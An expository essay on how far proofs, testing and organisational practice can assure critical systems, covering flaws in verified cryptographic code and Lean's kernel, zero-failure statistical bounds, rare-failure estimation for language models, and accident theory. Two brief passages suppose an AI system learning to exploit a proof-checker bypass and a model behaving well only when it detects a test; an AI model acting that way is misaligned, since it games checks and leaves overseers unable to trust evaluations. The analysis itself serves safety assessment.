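Faults in a specification or a proof are more worrying, because a reviewer may skip anything labelled "verified". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, not in the code that runs.

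Two of the four were errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's consultancy Symbolic Software, explains them in detail. To round a division by *N* to the nearest whole number, a program can add *N*/2, divide, and drop the remainder. One step of ML-KEM divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Another divides by a power of two, but the specification added 1,664 there too. When dividing by 2, it turned an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0.

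The running code had the right formula, so trying to prove that it met the wrong specification would have exposed the mismatch. But the build settings made the proof checker accept that part without checking it. The same default hid a proof's false statement that certain values fit in one bit, when they can be as large as 4,095. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes the fourth fault, a wrong specification of multiplication. Other proofs took it as an axiom, so those proofs don't guarantee that the code is correct.

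Replying to an earlier batch of findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". As far as these thirteen go, that remains true of the running code, but not of the specifications and proofs. His main argument is that verification leaves reviewers much less to examine. An older library, HACL*, has 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while bugs in the unverified code were more common. He also says that manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

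An assumption in a theorem can hide a fault even when every proof is complete. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a fault in SP1 Hypercube, a system that imitates a processor and produces cryptographic evidence that programs ran correctly on it. For one jump instruction, the processor standard requires adding two numbers and then setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 Hypercube left out the second step. The theorem about this instruction was still true because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, in which case the missing step makes no difference. An ordinary test suite found the fault. Gunton notes that the practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce the affected jumps.

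Sometimes the specification has no natural place for a requirement. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that tests caught a compiler storing values in a part of the processor that Apple's macOS reserves. The formal model described the hardware but not the operating system's rules, so a proof could easily have missed the error.

### Proved theorems and faulty proof checkers

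Specifications cause less trouble in mathematics than in other fields. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can compare a formal version with that sentence in a few minutes, however long the proof is. AI now produces machine-checked proofs of major theorems, including a very long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's Claude.

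Proof checkers can themselves contain errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a low-level text function outside the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced repairs to two faults in the kernel itself within a week in July. Either fault let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

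According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker. The two checkers had unrelated faults. An ordinary proof would not trigger the kernel fault, because exploiting it meant bypassing Lean's usual checks and sending a definition straight to the kernel. However, an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to look for the bypass.

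Like other software, verification tools benefit from testing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led developers to find and fix fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs.

### The probability of perfection

Because verification still leaves so much to trust, nobody can be certain that a verified program is faultless, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show why that probability is useful in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs.

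One example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed shutting down. The backup is much simpler and hard-wired.

If a main system and its backup were ordinary complex systems that each failed once in 1,000 demands, an assessor couldn't multiply the two rates and claim that they would fail together only once in a million, because a situation that causes one to fail is more likely to make the other fail too. An assessor can use a different calculation when the backup is simple enough to be perfect.

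1. A perfect backup never fails, so the pair can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect backup, that it fails every time the main system does.
3. The backup's design is either perfect or imperfect, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. A failure of the main system on a particular demand therefore doesn't make imperfection more likely, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

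If *p*A is the probability that the main system fails on a demand and *p*B is the probability that the backup is imperfect, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Assessors don't know these probabilities exactly, and they may suspect a mistake that affects both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement. If *C* is the probability of such a shared mistake, and *P*A and *P*B are the assessors' estimates of the other two, the bound becomes

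*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*A and 1 in 100 for *P*B. These give about one failure in 50,000 demands, which is fifty times better than the main system alone, even though the assessors allow a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect.

However, better proofs soon stop helping. If stronger evidence cut *P*B to 1 in 10,000, the bound would fall only to about 1 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from *C*.

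Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that the estimates for *P*B are also tentative. Recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false could improve them, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting that evidence. The studies of CompCert, lean-zip and the cryptographic libraries each examine a few chosen projects, so they don't give a general rate.

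### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI systems should have to carry proofs that they meet human requirements. AI could find the proofs, since a simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

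The labor required for machine-checked proof used to be a major obstacle. Huang and colleagues list about 31 person-years of effort for seL4, an operating-system core with over 10,000 lines of code. Now that AI agents can write programs like lean-zip along with their proofs, the specification is likely to be the harder part.

Engineers could prove that an AI system for setting insulin doses never orders more than a stated maximum. To prove that it never harms a patient, they would need to accurately model the patient's body, the patient's meals, and whether a nurse had entered the right weight. The proof would apply to that model, and a real patient might differ from it. Proving that a general-purpose assistant is harmless would be harder still, because much of the harm it could do depends on how people act on its advice. The same difficulty applies to the judge in Melo and colleagues' provably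 aligned designs.

Supporters can reply that narrow guarantees are still worth having, and that a guarantee is more useful if it concerns the hazard itself. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar argument from a 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer had issued the correct commands to move the fuel but couldn't transmit them, and the warning system was designed to ignore a separate low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore advise monitoring conditions such as the fuel in each tank, because the fault often lies in the requirements for individual components. An assistant's advice can't be monitored in the same way, because no instrument can measure whether it has misled someone.

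## Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Most systems have no proof of correctness, so people judge them by how they perform in tests and in use. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service, which are easy to confuse. Some complex products do prove extremely reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for such reliability comes from running many copies for years.

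### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tester runs a system *n* times and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are statistically independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure probability that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so

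*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 3 times in 1,000. If it failed more often than that, it would pass all 1,000 trials less than one time in twenty. The 99% limit is about 4.6/*n*. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/*n*. The same formulas work when *n* is hours of operation.

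According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), test results support a failure-rate estimate only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the tested ones and the testers detect every failure. The paper describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing without a jammer would not have revealed the problem, however long it continued.

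### A million years of testing

In civil aviation, the usual target for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

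Also in 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing a similar target would take. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, the average time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

| Units on test | Expected time until the first failure |
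|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit, testers would need to run the system without a failure for about three times the average time between failures at that limit.

Even when programmers fix the faults they find, testing can take too long to reach a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000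 years to find.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up before those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. In another system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

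A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. The record of earlier fixes doesn't show whether the latest one was good. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last change.

### What prior evidence can add

One objection is that engineers know more about a system than its test results, including who built it, how they built it, and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revising it as test results arrive.

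Littlewood and Strigini take this approach themselves. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely and the system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours without failure therefore justify giving a system only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. A more favourable prior gives a higher probability, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, not the test. In one of their examples, to conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, an assessor must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

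A good record with the same development method rarely justifies such a strong prior. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

A small doubt about a system's reliability can account for most of its expected failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that assessors should treat their confidence in a claim formally, because they can rarely be certain of it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it fails once in 1,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about one failure in 100,000 hours, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt.

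Simple designs are the most promising source of a strong prior because people can examine them thoroughly. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems and changing trusted designs in small steps. They also suggest designing the surrounding system so that no program has to be extraordinarily reliable. At Sizewell B, the limit for the main shutdown software was relaxed from one failure in 10,000 demands to one in 1,000. Littlewood reports that experts thought the evidence supported only the weaker figure, which proved sufficient when engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant.

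Littlewood and Strigini reassessed their argument in 2011. Faster computers had made it feasible to run far more simulated tests, but there was still doubt about whether the test equipment was sound and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if an output is correct, could be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle can't recognise some dangerous output, a billion more runs won't reduce that chance.

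They also denied having set a universal limit, although other writers had credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what people know about similar systems. They wrote that applying the same limit to a nuclear protection system and to air traffic control "would be absurd", because the first can in principle be a few lines of code, while the second involves huge networks of interacting programs.

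### Certifying aircraft software without a failure rate

Aviation authorities certify software without a demonstrated failure rate. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for developing and checking software at each level, with stricter objectives for levels where a failure would do more harm. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that meeting the objectives for a level does not imply a failure rate.

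Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this approach requires a very low failure probability but relies on evidence that can't establish it. Good practice makes faults less likely, but the US National Academies observe that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

Daniels and Tudor defend the standard and reject failure rates for most software. They argue that programs store information between runs, so the chance of failure can change from one run to the next. They imagine a program that works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Littlewood answers arguments of this kind by saying that probabilities still apply even if a program's behaviour is determined, because nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will arrive. In any case, the overflow example is a reason to trust clean tests less, and it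 doesn't strengthen the standard's evidence.

The service record is better evidence for their side. They report that in nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the standard and failed to implement its requirements. If the 27,000 jets then in service had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown about 2.4 billion hours. With no such losses in that time, the zero-failure bound would put the 95% upper limit on their rate at about 1.2 per billion hours. The fleet was smaller for much of that period, so the real limit is higher, but the record is still impressive.

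This evidence supports the process on average and in hindsight, but it can't show that a particular new program meets the target before it flies. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in this group, because the requirements allowed the software to push the nose down after a sensor failed.

Both sides accept that testing can't demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target in advance. They disagree about whether certifiers should express the remaining uncertainty as a probability. Littlewood and Strigini think certifiers should, because the calculation may show that confidence in a system is poorly founded.

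### How many trials an AI system needs

The same bound gives the number of representative, independent trials that an AI system must complete without a serious error to show that its rate of such errors is below a given level.

| Claimed rate of serious errors | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
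| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Publicly available safety tests are much smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that gives no harmful responses to these prompts could still have a harmful response rate as high as one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

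Tests often include many prompts written from the same template, which makes the results less independent. If each template has *m* prompts and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Scoring the outputs is another obstacle. A person who spent one minute on each of 3 million outputs would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic scorer is faster, but the result then depends on whether the scorer detects every serious error.

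Yet even rates this low matter when models are used so widely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a rate of one serious error per million queries, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 serious errors.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of failure-free trials, so testers can do better if they know something about how failures arise. Several recent methods use such knowledge.

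Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that had received extra training to make a particular failure rarer. They reversed the effect of that training until the failure was common, measured its rate, and extrapolated back to the trained model. With about 1,000 scored outputs, they could estimate probabilities down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires the model's token probabilities from both before and after the extra training, which outside testers often lack.

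Failures also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated many versions of simple arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about coloured balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Testing failure-prone versions more often, then correcting for the imbalance, reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) similarly concentrates testing on partly written outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

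Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a dangerous response, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000.

Such estimates can also be biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Some methods often estimated zero because they never found an input that triggered the event, while another tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable when the event would be catastrophic.

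These methods let testers measure some failure rates far below what simple counting could reach. But they must specify the failure in advance, and the extrapolation or search has to work for it. The original bound still applies to any kind of failure that nobody thought to look for, and even that bound holds only if the scorer would notice the failure.

### When the test no longer represents use

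Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, unless someone can justify applying the old results to the new version. That is hard to do for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input. Without that justification, a developer who releases an update every month would have to repeat the 3 million trials every month.

Changes in use have a similar effect. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but a sample of ordinary queries could not show whether they do. Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem, with scarcer data. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), severe outcomes are so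 rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, and miles driven on quiet suburban roads are poor evidence of safety in a crowded city.

A model that recognises tests undermines the inference more seriously. The bound is calculated as if each trial were a separate chance to fail. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass 3 million trials as easily as one, so the extra trials add almost no information about how it behaves in use. Kaur recommends checking how often a test procedure catches a model known to be unsafe. But if that model doesn't recognise the test and the new one does, the check will overstate how well the procedure works on the new one.

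## Accidents caused by interactions no one foresaw

A system with 1,000 parts that can each fail has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failures. Testers can check each part on its own but not every combination, and some accidents come from combinations nobody considered. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

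### Normal accident theory

Perrow sets out the theory in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The argument has five steps.

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as backups and alarms.
3. In an interactively complex system, small failures occasionally combine in a way that nobody anticipated. The combination can defeat the safeguards and leave the operators unable to tell what is happening.
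4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out how to stop it.
5. Such a system will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however well people run it.

Perrow calls an accident caused by unforeseen interactions a "normal accident" or "system accident." "Normal" means that the risk is built into the system, and he accepts that these accidents are rare. In most accidents, a component fails with predictable consequences, and he considers such accidents preventable.

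A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that are hard to see or predict. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can disturb the other. A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
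| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | University |

Engineers can understand why a dam broke, even though nobody can stop the water once it does. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but they can work around a problem such as a teacher's absence by having a colleague fill in.

Perrow adds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

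### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, workers at Three Mile Island were clearing a blocked pipe in the equipment that purified water for the steam generators. Water probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before. The valves closed and the main feedwater pumps stopped.

| Time since the pumps stopped | What happened | What the operators saw or believed |
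|---|---|---|
| Within 8 seconds | A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down but kept producing some heat | A normal response, along with the first of more than 100 alarms |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed but stuck open, and coolant kept escaping | A light showed that the power holding the valve open was off, so they assumed it had shut |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps were running, but closed valves blocked both lines | An operator noticed the pumps but missed two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag |
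| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor | A rising gauge suggested that the reactor already had plenty of water |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators cut this flow to less than a tenth | Their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely |
| 5½ minutes | Coolant began to boil, and steam pushed water towards the gauge | The gauge kept rising |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak | Accounts differ about whose idea it was |

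Perrow writes that over half the core melted at Three Mile Island, and that someone who had just arrived prevented a worse accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one alone. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six human, design and mechanical failures, so the number depends on how people divide up the events. Most accounts mention the blocked emergency lines. An operator opened them after eight minutes, and investigators found that the delay added to the confusion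 but had no other significant effect on the outcome.

Someone could probably also have foreseen the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The anti-nuclear group NIRS says that an inspector raised concerns about the event and was told to keep to his own job. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, describes how an operator there realised what was happening and recovered. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, considers an alternative to Perrow's explanation, and the Ohio event is a good reason to want one. Perrow's defenders can reply that plants have countless minor mishaps and that people can identify the important ones only in hindsight. That reply is more convincing for a leaking air line than for the Ohio event, which closely resembled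 the later accident.

### Organisations with few accidents

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work but had few serious accidents. They came to call these high reliability organisations. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts, one of the founders of this research, lists the original three organisations as US Navy aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

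*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers where nearly the whole crew changed about every 40 months and almost everyone was learning a job, teaching one, or doing both. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger, and his superiors did not punish him if he was wrong. During landings, as many as a dozen people monitored the same communications for anything out of place.

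An aircraft carrier's arresting gear uses cables to stop landing aircraft. For each landing, separate teams set its four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and had lost no aircraft to a setting error. The zero-failure bound from testing would put the 95% upper limit at about three losses per million settings. Veterans recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, and researchers estimated a rate of about one per million. But nobody recorded the errors that crews corrected in time, so these figures can't show how many accidents the cross-checks prevented.

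Air traffic control and electric utilities relied more on long training, careful selection and stable teams. Controllers also kept aircraft at least five miles apart, which left time to correct mistakes.

Roberts lists the practices that researchers credited for these records:

- In an emergency, the people with the most expertise make the decisions, whatever their rank.
- Managers monitor routine decisions and step in only when something is about to go wrong.
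- Training never stops.
- Urgent information travels by several channels.
- Equipment has backups, and a second person watches safety-critical work.

The first practice partly resolves Perrow's dilemma, because it lets an organisation run as a hierarchy in normal times and decentralise in a crisis.

Naval aviation did become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not rates per flight, and the Navy also adopted angled decks and better landing aids, so the working practices can't account for the whole decline.

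### Objections to both schools

Leveson and colleagues argue that neither Perrow nor the Berkeley researchers define complexity and coupling well enough to settle their dispute. Perrow rates whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. For instance, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favour loosely coupled designs. The Berkeley researchers treated air traffic control as tightly coupled, but its separate sectors and wide spacing make it loosely coupled. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) conclude that the safety of such loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow.

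Even people who use Perrow's criteria for a system accident disagree about famous cases. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl met the criteria, but Perrow says neither was a system accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes.

Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents. If he did, finding more accidents in the tightly coupled group would prove little.

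Leveson and colleagues find that Perrow's chart matches accident records poorly. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in its most dangerous corner but have excellent safety records, while mining and manufacturing rank low but have many accidents. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's theory concerns one rare type of accident, and he attributes most mining accidents to component failures. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as an example of dangerous manufacturing, but Perrow's chart lists them separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

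They object that the Berkeley research chose organisations for their good records. Without a comparison with organisations that had bad records, nobody can tell whether the practices caused the success. Roberts concedes that most of the research still selects cases this way and that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of high reliability. She once proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation would pass this test, since it could fail at any second.

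Both schools also tend to equate reliability with safety. Operators who reliably follow their training can cause an accident if the training is wrong, as at Three Mile Island. Similarly, letting anyone halt work protects people only if halting is safe. Waving off a landing at sea is almost always safe because there is little other traffic, but at busy airports, airliners that abandoned their landings have come too close to others taking off on crossing runways.

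### Reasonable beliefs that prove false

A different kind of unavoidable accident can begin with a single part. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because engineers held a belief that was reasonable at the time but false. Its main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of the Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft.

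Boeing had designed the fuselage to tear safely. Straps divided the metal skin into small panels, so a crack would change direction at a strap and open a flap, letting the air out gradually. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length. On flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

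Boeing had tested for metal fatigue by pressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, and no major cracks appeared. But that section was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped between its badly bonded metal sheets and corroded them. Boeing later tested an old airframe too, but its bonding was also sound.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with normal accidents such as Three Mile Island. The exact combination of failures there would probably never recur, and it taught engineers little about valves. A false belief keeps causing accidents until someone corrects it. In 1954, a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea, and investigators could not find the cause. About three months later, another Comet broke up for the same reason, metal fatigue. Epistemic accidents are therefore instructive. They are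 also more likely with new materials and designs, which Downer says helps explain why aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites.

It is debatable how reasonable the belief was. US investigators called Aloha's maintenance deficient, while the airline said it had followed every official requirement. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking. Downer's argument relies on the narrower claim that engineers didn't know the cracks could join so quickly. A reviewer who had learned the same theory of fatigue would probably have approved the design.

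### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard, such as an alarm, a procedure or an inspection, has holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes come from mistakes at the moment of the accident, and others from design or management decisions whose flaws have gone unnoticed for years. Extra layers help most when their holes are unrelated, since a common-cause failure can open holes in several layers at once.

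The model helps explain why most faults do no harm. It is harder to test, because it doesn't specify what counts as a layer or how to measure the holes.

Cook similarly writes that complex systems normally "run as broken systems", and that they keep working because they have backups and people adapt to the faults. The mix of faults changes constantly as parts, staff and technology change. After an accident, reviewers usually find earlier near-accidents, and knowing the outcome makes these warnings seem more obvious than they were.

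This makes accident reports hard to learn from. If investigators find two faults in a wrecked plant, they tend to blame those faults. Perrow points out that nobody investigates the plants that had the same two faults and no accident. Likewise, an auditor who finds twenty faults in a working plant can't tell from the number alone how close it is to an accident.

Cook also claims that the same accident is extraordinarily unlikely to happen twice because the pattern of faults keeps changing. The two Comet accidents are a counterexample, since their fault was in the design and didn't change between flights.

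### Safeguards that cause accidents

Adding a safeguard adds another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown.

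Safeguards can also encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had primary and backup O-rings to seal the joints between sections of its booster rockets. According to Leveson and colleagues, confidence in the backups contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. A primary O-ring and its backup then both failed.

A simple calculation shows when a safeguard is worth adding. Suppose a system has *a* accidents a year without it. The safeguard prevents a share *s* of these but causes *b* new accidents a year. The new rate is

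(1 − *s*) × *a* + *b*

so the safeguard helps only if *s* × *a* is greater than *b*. Suppose it prevents 90% of the old accidents and causes one new accident in 100,000 years. In a system with one accident in 1,000 years, it cuts the rate to about one in 9,000. In a system with only one accident in 200,000 years, the same safeguard roughly doubles the rate. The safer a system already is, the more easily an addition can make it worse, and *b* is hard to estimate because the new accidents are rare and unfamiliar.

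Leveson and colleagues accept much of Perrow's case against redundancy but say that he overlooks other ways to improve safety. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections between parts, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from accidents without predicting every cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship.

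### What "inevitable" means for a rare event

Falling accident rates can't refute the bare claim that accidents are inevitable, because that claim includes no prediction of how often they will happen. If a complex, tightly coupled system becomes safer, Perrow can say that it has become simpler or more loosely coupled, as he does for air traffic control. He even allows that nuclear plants may become highly reliable in time. His opponents can be just as flexible. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how supporters of nuclear power, such as the physicist Edward Teller, take the accident as proof that the effects of accidents can be contained.

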